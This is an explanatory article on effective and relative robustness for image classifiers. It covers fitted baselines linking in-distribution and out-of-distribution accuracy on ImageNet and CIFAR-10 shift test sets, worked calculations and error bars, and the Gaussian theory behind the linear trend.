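# Effective robustness: measuring out-of-distribution accuracy against a fitted accuracy baseline

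## Why robustness is separated from accuracy

Effective robustness is the amount by which a machine-learning model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary test data predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed the measure for image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They wanted to separate two reasons a model may do well on unfamiliar pictures: it may cope better with change, or it may simply be a better classifier everywhere.

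### Classifiers, test sets and shifts

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". Developers fit it to a training set of labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy, the percentage of pictures it labels correctly, on a test set of pictures not used in training. Both sets usually come from the same source and are collected in the same way, so they share a statistical distribution. A high score then supports predictions only about further pictures from that distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call performance on such a test set in-distribution (ID) performance. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is the same model's performance on the same task with data collected or produced differently. For example, a classifier of wildlife photographs works out of distribution when its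 pictures come from cameras at new sites, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.

Many models are pretrained on a large general collection of data and then fine-tuned on the training set of a particular task. Zero-shot use means applying a pretrained model to a task without any training on that task's data. A recurring example in this literature is CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on about 400 million pictures with accompanying text. CLIP can classify a picture given only a list of class names, by comparing the picture with each name and picking the one that fits best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, also reports results from fitting a classifier to the model's internal features using ImageNet's training data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, while average accuracy on shifted test sets fell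 slightly. For a model like this, "in-distribution" refers to the training set of the task, here ImageNet, regardless of the pretraining data.

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set consists only of unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. ImageNet-C, the usual synthetic example, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital corruption to ImageNet pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 types of corruption, and *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists five levels of severity. Adversarial attacks, which change pixels very slightly to cause an error, are also synthetic. Experimenters can define a synthetic shift exactly and apply it to any picture. They can't define a natural shift this way because many things about the pictures change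 at once, but it is closer to what a deployed system encounters.

The table below gives the sizes of the test sets that recur throughout the literature. For comparison, ImageNet's training set has about 1.2 million images and CIFAR-10's has 50,000.

| Test set | Images | Classes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 1,000 | Web photographs; the ordinary ID test |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's procedure |
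| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313 (113 shared with ImageNet) | Objects in people's homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, embroidery, toys, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches, 50 per class |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | Colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels; the ordinary ID test |
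| CIFAR-10.1 | about 2,000 | 10 | A remake of the CIFAR-10 test set |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 2,000 | 10 | A second remake, with different annotators |

The five shifted sets for ImageNet often appear together, and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a single average across them, but they test quite different things. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) deliberately collected for ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made ImageNet-Sketch by running image searches for "sketch of" each class name and cleaning the results by hand. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to pose objects at home according to random instructions, so that a model could not rely on an object's usual background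 or angle. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

ImageNet-A differs from the other test sets because its creators used a model to choose the images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded labelled photographs, deleted every one that a ResNet-50 (a widely used neural network) classified correctly, and picked clear images from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after this filtering and 80 reached the final set. The team estimates that people still classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The images are therefore hard largely for models, and especially for the ResNet-50 used to filter them.

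### The remade test sets

By 2018, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had been standard benchmarks for almost ten years, and research groups had tuned one model after another against the same test images. When a model is selected this way, part of its score may come from peculiarities of those images, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the scores could still be trusted. The obvious check is a new test set of the same kind.

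The team worked hard to make the new pictures the same kind as the originals. CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. The team traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and drew new pictures from the most common keywords in matching proportions. This matching matters because the mix of keywords within a class can be unexpected. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, was "stealth bomber". One author selected the new pictures, as student annotators had done for the original set, and another checked them, as the original researchers had. Nobody ran a classifier on the new pictures until the set was finished.

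All 30 models in the study lost accuracy. VGG and ResNet networks, two widely used designs, fell from about 93% to about 85%. But the models' ranking hardly changed. One model dropped four places and a few moved by three, mostly among models whose original scores were within a percentage point of each other.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, then did the same for ImageNet and enlarged the CIFAR-10 comparison. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, and again the order of the models was nearly the same on the old and the new pictures. A straight line summarised each relationship:

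- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The next table sets the measured accuracies of some of their models beside the values that these two formulas give.

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Value on the line (%) | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 16 → 14 |
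| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 23 → 24 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 30 → 30 |
| *ImageNet* | | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 65 → 65 |

For most of these models, accuracy on the original test set alone predicts accuracy on the new one to within a percentage point. The fit is poor only at the lowest accuracies, for a method that predates modern neural networks.

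Chance cannot account for the drops. With 10,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. Adaptive overfitting is also an unlikely cause. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the later and more heavily tuned models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old, but both slopes are above 1, so they gained more. Recht and colleagues concede that this does not exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new pictures by the same amount. They favor the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder.

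The size of the accuracy drop depends on how the pictures are chosen. For ImageNet, at least ten paid annotators judged whether each candidate picture showed its class, and the share who accepted it is the picture's selection frequency. ImageNetV2 matches the selection frequencies of the original validation set, and models scored an average of 11.8 points lower on it. When the team instead took pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop was 3.2 points. With the most frequently accepted pictures of each class, the models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on the original. A straight line fitted the accuracies well in all three versions.

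Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a flaw in the matching. Ten annotators give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is, so a doubtful picture sometimes scores high by luck. This happens more often in a raw pool from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, than in ImageNet, where earlier annotators had already removed doubtful pictures. Matching on these estimates therefore let harder pictures into ImageNetV2. With 40 new annotators per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

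This changes the explanation for the drop in accuracy, but not the measured accuracies on ImageNetV2 or the line fitted to them. It also suggests that the size of a drop describes a model poorly, because the same classifiers lost twelve points or gained two depending on how the images were sampled. Their ranking relative to one another was far more stable.

### Accuracy as a confounder

If accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on shifted data this well, anything that improves a classifier in general will also raise its score on shifted data. For example, ResNet-152 beats VGG-19 by 4.1 points on ImageNet and 5.1 points on ImageNetV2. Given the ImageNet lead, the fitted line predicts a lead of about 4.6 points on ImageNetV2, so only about 0.5 points could be due to robustness. Someone who looked only at ImageNetV2 could therefore overestimate how much the ResNet design helps a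 model resist distribution shift.

A confounder is a third quantity that varies with the thing under study and can produce the effect by itself. Taori and colleagues argue that ID accuracy is a confounder in robustness research. Papers typically presented a technique as a robustness gain because accuracy on some shifted test set had gone up, but in many cases higher accuracy on the ordinary test set was enough to explain the rise. Such a technique is still useful to someone who cares only about results on shifted data, but the higher score does not establish that it addresses the shift in particular.

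Two results from the first CIFAR-10 remake show the difference. Adding Cutout, a training method that blanks out part of each training picture, to a Wide ResNet raised accuracy by about 1 point on the old test set and 2.2 points on the new one. The second gain is not far from what the slope of the fitted line (1.62 in that study) predicts. Adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old test set and about 1.5 points on the new one. General improvement alone would give a gain of about 0.2 points on the new set, so this result looks more like effective robustness. The evidence is weak, though, because the new test set has only about 2,000 pictures and the margin of error on each new accuracy is more than a point.

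Using the drop from ID to OOD accuracy to remove the confounder is also misleading, because the drop can shrink when a model gets worse on ID data. A classifier that guessed at random would have no drop at all. In a comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on the matching 200 classes of ImageNet and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a gap of 56 points. A model with adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to provoke errors, scored 74.9% and 31.4%, a gap of only 43.5 points. It was worse on both test sets, and its gap was smaller mainly because it had lost so much accuracy on ordinary photographs.

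Which model looks more robust can depend on whether the drop is measured in accuracy points or as a relative increase in errors. In the 2018 results of Recht and colleagues, a ResNeXt network lost 6.8 points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and the older cuda-convnet lost 11.0, which favours the ResNeXt. But the ResNeXt's error rate nearly tripled, from 3.6% to 10.4%, while cuda-convnet's only about doubled.

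Taori and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with two hypothetical models. Model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one. Model B has 90% and 76%. If "more robust" means more accurate on shifted data, B is more robust by 1 percentage point. If it means losing less accuracy under the shift, A is more robust, because its accuracy drops by 5 points and B's drops by 14. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust, even though B is more accurate on both test sets.

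The four percentages are not enough to judge A and B, because they leave out how other models behave. Suppose that ordinary classifiers with 80% on the standard test set usually reach about 68% on the shifted one. Then A's 75% is remarkable. If they usually reach 75%, A is a typical model, and its drop is small because the shift is easy. B's 76% could likewise be good, ordinary or disappointing for a model with 90% on the standard test set. Judging either model requires an expected OOD accuracy for each level of ID accuracy, and the regular pattern in the remade test sets suggests that this can be estimated from other models. Effective robustness measures whether a model does better on the shifted data than models with its ID accuracy usually do, and by how many points.

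## Computing effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues define a baseline function, β, that gives the OOD accuracy expected at each level of ID accuracy, and they estimate it from the accuracies of many ordinary models. Effective robustness, ρ, is a model's OOD accuracy minus the value of β at its ID accuracy. Relative robustness, τ, compares a model that uses a particular robustness technique with the same model without it.

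### The procedure

1. **Choose two test sets for the same task.** One supplies the ID accuracy and the other the OOD accuracy.
2. **Match their classes.** If the shifted set covers only some of the classes, measure ID accuracy on those classes alone.
3. **Choose the baseline models.** Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, which had seen only ImageNet's own training set and involved no technique aimed at robustness.
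4. **Transform both accuracies of every baseline model.** The logit of an accuracy a, written as a fraction, is logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where it gave Taori and colleagues the best straight-line fit.
5. **Fit a line by least squares.** The slope A and intercept B are the values that minimise the sum of squared vertical distances between the transformed points and the line.
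6. **Transform back.** The inverse of the logit is expit(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the expected OOD accuracy at ID accuracy x is β(x) = expit(A · logit(x) + B).
7. **Subtract.** For a model f, ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

The line needs fitting only once for a pair of test sets, and anyone can then compare a new model against it. ρ is in percentage points, not logits, because the subtraction comes after converting logits back to accuracies. The same gap in logits therefore gives a different ρ depending on the expected accuracy. A model 0.1 logits above the line has a ρ of 2.5 points where the expected accuracy is 50%, but only 0.9 points where it is 90%.

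Class matching matters because a test with fewer possible labels is usually easier. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Measured from that score, its drop on ImageNet-R would be 40 points, instead of the 56 that Hendrycks and colleagues found using the 200 matching classes. The 16-point difference comes from the choice of ImageNet classes, not from the change from photographs to paintings.

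Taori and colleagues measured ID accuracy for each shifted set on the part of the ImageNet test set with the same classes. This meant 113 classes for ObjectNet and 200 for ImageNet-A, and on both shifted sets they counted predictions only over classes shared with ImageNet. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames with broader labels, which correspond to 30 and 24 groups of ImageNet classes, respectively. They also plotted all the results against accuracy on the full ImageNet test set and found the same overall pattern. A mismatch in classes affects the baseline models as well as the model under study, so the fitted line accounts for much of its effect, whereas a raw drop in accuracy includes no such correction.

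In the definition of ρ, β need not be a single straight line. On ImageNet-A, whose creators used a ResNet-50 to filter the images, models score close to chance if their ImageNet accuracy is below a ResNet-50's. Above that level, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted β separately below and above that level. They also allow that on other shifts the expected accuracy might depend on a model's architecture, for example, as well as its ID accuracy.

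This flexibility drew criticism when the paper was under review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One reviewer agreed with controlling for accuracy but was not convinced that the proposed line was the best way to do it, and asked what users should do if it failed to fit some future test set. Another reviewer thought the concern valid but not serious, because the line predicted accuracy very well on every test set except ImageNet-A and a bad fit could itself be a sign of an interesting benchmark. Since the fit can fail, it is worth looking at the scatter of the baseline models before trusting any value of ρ.

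### A worked example on ImageNetV2

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the coefficients of a line from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, fitted to accuracies that Recht and colleagues had published. The slope A is 0.9225 and the intercept B is −0.4896. For a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the calculation runs as follows:

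- logit(0.76) = ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.153
- 0.9225 × 1.153 − 0.4896 = 0.574
- β(0.76) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.574)) = 0.640

The expected accuracy on ImageNetV2 is about 64.0%. If the model scores 66%, its effective robustness ρ is about +2.0 points. If it scores 63%, ρ is about −1.0 points.

The coefficients are easier to interpret as odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. At 76% accuracy the odds are 3.17 to 1. The line raises them to the power 0.9225, which gives 2.90, and multiplies the result by e^(−0.4896), or 0.61. The resulting odds are 1.77 to 1, which is again an accuracy of 64.0%. If every model were as accurate on the new pictures as on the original ones, A would be 1 and B would be 0.

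If the shifted test set is taken to be ImageNetV2, the same line shows which of Taori and colleagues' two hypothetical models has the higher effective robustness. Model A has an ID accuracy of 80%, which gives an expected shifted accuracy of 68.8%. Its actual shifted accuracy is 75%, so its ρ is about +6.2. Model B has an ID accuracy of 90%, which gives an expected 82.3%. Its actual shifted accuracy is 76%, so its ρ is about −6.3.

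These coefficients apply to only one pair of test sets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, Andreassen and colleagues obtained a slope of 0.8318 and an intercept of −0.4736. *Interpreting CLIP* uses a line for the average accuracy over five shifted ImageNet test sets, with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49. On that line, a model with 76% on ImageNet has an expected accuracy of about 35%, compared with 64% on the line for ImageNetV2 alone. An effective robustness of +5 points is therefore hard to interpret unless the author names both test sets and the fit.

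### Comparison with the accuracy gap and the accuracy ratio

Two simpler measures need no baseline models. The gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, and the ratio is OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. Both change along the fitted line, even though every model on the line has zero effective robustness. The table applies the ImageNetV2 coefficients to four hypothetical models that lie exactly on the line.

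| ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 47.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 70 | 57.2 | 12.8 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 80 | 68.8 | 11.2 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 90 | 82.3 | 7.7 | 0.91 | 0 |

The model with 90% looks considerably more robust than the one with 60% by either simple measure, although both do exactly as well as expected. The simple measures can also rank two models in the opposite order from ρ. Suppose a model with 60% on ImageNet scored 50% on ImageNetV2. Its gap of 10 points and ratio of 0.83 would both be worse than those of the 90% model in the table, but its ρ would be +2.9, compared with zero for the 90% model.

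A model's effective robustness, ρ, equals the gap expected at its ID accuracy minus its actual gap. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a large network trained with 300 million extra images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues calculate that the expected gap on ImageNetV2 at this accuracy is 8.6 points. The actual gap is 7.5 points, so the model's effective robustness is 1.1 points.

This relation also means that equal values of ρ at very different ID accuracies do not represent equal progress. Taori and colleagues argue that an ideal model would have no substantial gap, because people have checked the labels of the shifted test sets. On the ImageNetV2 line, removing the gap entirely would require a ρ of 12.9 points at 60% ID accuracy but only 7.7 at 90%. A ρ of +5 points therefore closes about two-fifths of the expected gap at 60% and about two-thirds at 90%.

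The ratio remains in use. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration and several kinds of robustness. For OOD robustness, it divided accuracy on each of five shifted test sets by ImageNet accuracy and took the geometric mean of the five ratios. Eleven adversarially trained models had a higher average ratio than their ordinary counterparts (0.63 against 0.60) but lower average ImageNet accuracy (74% against 82%). Multiplying the averages gives a rough accuracy on the shifted images of 47% for the adversarially trained models and 49% for the ordinary ones, so accuracy on shifted data probably fell slightly even though the ratio rose. The rise in the ratio was also too small to pass even the loosest of the study's three significance thresholds.

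A ratio can also exceed 1, meaning that measured accuracy is higher on sketches, silhouettes and other altered pictures than on ordinary photographs. Hesse and colleagues report 1.04 for a large CLIP model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio can be inflated because the denominator is always accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, even though some shifted sets, such as ImageNet-R, contain fewer.

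The choice of measure matters less when models differ greatly in robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* reports both ρ and the ratio and reaches similar conclusions from each. One of its zero-shot CLIP models scores 68% on ImageNet and an average of 60% on the five shifted sets. A network with the same architecture, trained only on ImageNet, scores 80% and 41%. The ratios are 0.88 and 0.51, and the values of ρ from the paper's fitted line are about +31 and +2. No plausible correction for ID accuracy would reverse that order. Differences of a few points are much more common, and for those the correction can change which model ranks as more robust.

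### Error bars and small values of ρ

The uncertainty in an effective robustness value comes from the model's two measured accuracies and from the fitted line. Published plots usually show these sources separately, with error bars on the points and a shaded band around the line.

The error bars reflect the limited number of test pictures. If a model labels k of n pictures correctly, its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures could be somewhat higher or lower than k/n. Taori and colleagues and Andreassen and colleagues both use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are computed directly from the binomial distribution. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of labeling k or more pictures correctly. The upper end is the true accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of labeling k or fewer correctly. Andreassen and colleagues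 draw 95% intervals, and Taori and colleagues draw wider 99.5% intervals. In a plot of about 200 models, about ten of the 95% intervals could miss the true accuracy by chance, compared with about one of the 99.5% intervals.

In the worked example, the model's score of 66% on ImageNetV2 (10,000 images) has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points. Its score of 76% on ImageNet (50,000 images) has a margin of about 0.4 points, and an error of that size would shift the expected accuracy by a similar amount. If the two errors are treated as independent, the combined margin is about one point, so sampling error could easily produce a ρ of +0.5 but is unlikely to produce one of +2.0. The video test sets are much smaller, so their margins are wider. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about 2.9 points for ImageNet-Vid-Robust (1,109 images) and 1.9 points for YTBB-Robust (2,530 images).

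The band around the line shows how much the fit might have varied with a different collection of baseline models. Taori and colleagues estimate this by bootstrapping. They draw models at random from the baseline collection with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They fit a line to the sample, repeat the process 1,000 times, and shade the region that holds the middle 95% of the lines.

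This band shows the uncertainty in the line's position, which can be very small when the line is fitted to 78 models. It does not show how far individual models typically lie from the line, so an ordinary model may well fall outside it.

The spread of ρ among the standard models is a better yardstick for a small ρ. In Taori and colleagues' ImageNetV2 results, GoogLeNet has a ρ of +1.01 and the usual ResNet-50 has −0.77, although neither uses a robustness technique. Even the testbed's four separately trained standard ResNet-50s, whose ImageNet accuracies lie between 75.7% and 76.1%, have ρ values of −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31. A paper that compared the first of these with the last could report a gain in ρ of more than a point from a technique that had no effect.

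On ImageNetV2, a single value within about one point of zero is weak evidence. Andreassen and colleagues count a ρ above 1 point as high and describe such models as exceedingly rare. The scatter is narrower for the most accurate models. The standard models with more than 80% on ImageNet all lie between −0.64 and +0.50, so EfficientNet-L2's +1.1 is somewhat more noteworthy than GoogLeNet's +1.0. Agreement among related models also strengthens the evidence. Four ResNeXt networks pretrained on Instagram pictures have values from +1.26 to +1.59, and four deviations so similar in direction and size would be unlikely by chance. However, all four were tested on the same pictures, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

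### Relative robustness

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, because ρ says nothing about the level of accuracy. A technique might lower both ID and OOD accuracy but lower the OOD accuracy by less than the line predicts. Its ρ would go up, and everyone who used it would get worse results. Taori and colleagues introduced relative robustness to catch this. If f is a model without the technique and f′ is the same model with it, then

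τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f).

Adversarial training is the clearest case. Taori and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which measures whether a model's answers stay correct despite small changes between neighbouring video frames. ID accuracy here is accuracy on one selected frame from each video. For OOD accuracy, a model must also correctly label up to 20 nearby frames that people judged similar, and a single mistake counts as a failure. Adversarial training could plausibly help because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, much like an image before and after an adversarial attack.

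Adversarial training helps a great deal when measured by effective robustness. The mean ρ of all the adversarially trained models was +6.7 points. Those built on ResNet-50, for which a plain ResNet-50 is the natural comparison, had a mean ρ of +4.3 but a mean τ of −8.5. Someone who needed stable labels on these videos would have done better, on average, with the plain network. The two measures disagreed less on YTBB-Robust, with a mean ρ of +3.9 and a mean τ of −0.7 for the ResNet-50 models.

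The two results fit together once τ is split into parts. If x and x′ are the ID accuracies of f and f′, then

τ(f′) = [β(x′) − β(x)] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)].

The first bracket is the change in OOD accuracy predicted from the change in ID accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness. If the plain ResNet-50 lies close to the line, the figures for ImageNet-Vid-Robust imply that adversarial training lowered the expected accuracy by about 13 points, and that a gain in effective robustness offset about 4 of them.

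Each combination of signs occurs among the ResNet-50 variants in the testbed. The examples in the table involve adversarial training, training on pictures with JPEG compression or artificial fog, and CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. Taori and colleagues give the values for the video test sets. The two values of τ for ImageNetV2 are estimates from their published accuracies and values of ρ and the line of Andreassen and colleagues.

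| ρ | τ | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | More accurate on shifted data than the original model, and more than its ID accuracy predicts | JPEG training, single frames of YTBB-Robust: ρ +5.4, τ +6.3 |
| + | − | Above the line, but less accurate on shifted data than the original model | Adversarial training, ImageNet-Vid-Robust: mean ρ +4.3, mean τ −8.5 |
| − | + | More accurate on shifted data than the original model, but below the line | CutMix, ImageNetV2: ρ −1.1, τ about +2.6 |
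| − | − | Less accurate on shifted data than the original model, and below the line | Fog training, ImageNetV2: ρ −0.8, τ about −5.4 |

Taori and colleagues require a useful robustness technique to have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, and they found no model with large values of both. CutMix improved accuracy on both test sets but showed no sign of addressing the shift. A technique that helps on one shift also may not help on another. For example, the JPEG-trained network that did well on YTBB-Robust has an effective robustness ρ of −0.2 on ImageNetV2.

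The sign of ρ can be misleading if the original model was already off the line. The plain ResNet-50 has a ρ of −0.77 on ImageNetV2, so CutMix changed it by only about −0.3, well within the usual scatter. Similarly, a technique could halve a model's high ρ and still leave it positive. Assessing the technique rather than the finished model requires comparing ρ before and after the technique is applied.

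The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the fitted line also pointed out that Taori and colleagues do not specify how to choose the comparison model for τ, and asked what to do if the proposed improvement is a new architecture. A new way of training a ResNet-50 can be compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, and most of the values of τ that the team reports are for variants of that network. A new architecture has no such natural counterpart, because it is not a modified version of any one model. On ImageNetV2, for example, the relative robustness of ResNet-152 is +5.1 points if it is compared with the version of VGG-19 that uses batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training), and −5.2 points if it is compared with PNASNet. Its ρ is the same in both cases. It is also hard to choose a comparison for models such as CLIP, which differ from earlier classifiers in architecture, data and training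 method at once.

One could choose a comparison model of the same size or one that cost the same to train, but each rule would give a different τ. Choosing one with the same ID accuracy would make the first bracket of the formula zero and reduce τ to a difference in effective robustness, so τ would no longer be a separate check. For a new architecture, the plain ID and OOD accuracies alongside ρ are more informative than a τ computed against an arbitrary comparison model.

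## Why accuracies fall on a line: theory and its tests

ρ means little unless the baseline models follow a stable trend, and older theory gives no reason to expect one. The classical guarantees for a model trained on one distribution and tested on another bound the difference between its two accuracies by a distance between the distributions. As Miller and colleagues point out, such a bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when OOD accuracy nearly equals ID accuracy. On ImageNetV2, models lost more than ten points of accuracy, but their OOD accuracy was still predictable to within about one point.

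Recht and colleagues offered an early explanation alongside their remake of the ImageNet test set. They assumed that each picture has a hardness drawn from a normal distribution, that each model has a single skill level k, and that a model labels a picture correctly with probability Φ(k − hardness), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A model's accuracy is then Φ((k − m)/√(1 + s²)), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of hardness in the test set. The probit of accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), is linear in k on both test sets, so the models lie on a line when one probit is plotted against the other. But this follows almost directly from assuming that models differ in only one number, and it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in a real picture.

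### Two Gaussian classes and a random shift

Miller and colleagues start from the data instead. Inputs are lists of d numbers and belong to two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + κΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α rescales the distance between the classes, γ rescales the noise, Δ is a unit vector in a random direction, and κ sets how far the centres move along it. A linear classifier with weights θ outputs +1 if θ·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Its two accuracies are related as follows.

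1. **ID accuracy.** The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so acc_ID = Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). The fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio: the separation between the classes along θ, divided by the noise along θ.
2. **OOD accuracy.** With the shifted centre and noise, acc_OOD = Φ(θ·μ′/(γσ‖θ‖)).
3. **Probits.** Substituting μ′ and applying Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies gives Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (κ/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ), where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
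4. **The leftover term.** In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The chance that the cosine exceeds z in size is at most 2e^(−dz²/2), so its typical size is about 1/√d.

Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues follows. With probability at least 1 − ε,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)| ≤ (κ/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/ε)/d).

The slope is α/γ, and the deviation from the line shrinks as d^(−1/2).

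The team simulated this setting with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, κ = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. With these values, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has an expected OOD accuracy of 81.5%. The leftover term is typically about 0.05 probits, or 1.3 points at that accuracy, and the theorem's 95% bound on this term is 0.14 probits. The bound widens only to 0.23 probits if it must hold for a thousand classifiers at once, because it depends on the number of classifiers only through a logarithm.

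The theorem requires only that θ be independent of Δ, which is true of any classifier trained purely on ID samples. More training data or a different penalty on large weights may change the signal-to-noise ratio, but that only moves the classifier along the line. In the simulation, logistic and ridge regressions followed the predicted line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests did too, although the theorem does not cover these nonlinear models.

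### The missing intercept

The theorem's line has no intercept, and the probit of 50% is zero, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy should also have 50% OOD accuracy. This is natural with two classes, where 50% is chance. Fits to real data with many classes look different. On the ImageNetV2 line of Andreassen and colleagues, 50% ID accuracy corresponds to 38% OOD accuracy. That line uses logits, but the logit of 50% is also zero, so the choice of scale does not explain the mismatch.

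The fixed point may be chance accuracy. The same line, extrapolated far below the fitted accuracies, gives 0.105% OOD accuracy at an ID accuracy of 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10.1 line gives 9.1% at 10%, which is chance for 10 classes. These values only suggest that the fixed point is chance, because Theorem 1 covers only two classes. The hardness model of Recht and colleagues does produce an intercept, which is negative when the shifted pictures are harder on average.

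### Three departures from the line

Miller and colleagues changed their setting in three ways that break the trend.

The cosine need not be small if someone chooses the shift Δ after seeing the classifier. The team pointed a shift of length only 0.03 directly against one of its simulated classifiers (a cosine of −1). For a classifier with 90% ID accuracy, this lowers the expected OOD accuracy from 81.5% to about 66%. Adversarial attacks are the clearest real example. ImageNet-A is arguably a milder one, since its trend bends at a ResNet-50's accuracy.

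**Pretraining data that carry information about the shift.** A classifier that has learned something about Δ can have a positive cosine with Δ, which puts the classifier above the line. In the simulated setting, a cosine of just 0.03 (an angle of 88.3° instead of 90°) raises the expected OOD accuracy from 81.5% to 91.5%. To test this, the team added 0, 50 or 100 training samples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. The extra samples improved OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. For each number of extra samples, the models still fell roughly on their own line, although the theorem no longer guarantees one.

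**A changed covariance.** The covariance matrix Σ records how much each input varies and how inputs vary together. Theorem 1 assumes noise of equal strength in all directions. For a general Σ, the probit of ID accuracy is θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ). If the shift adds independent noise of variance v to every input, the probit of OOD accuracy is θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ + v‖θ‖²). The ratio of the two probits depends on θ, so classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have different OOD accuracies.

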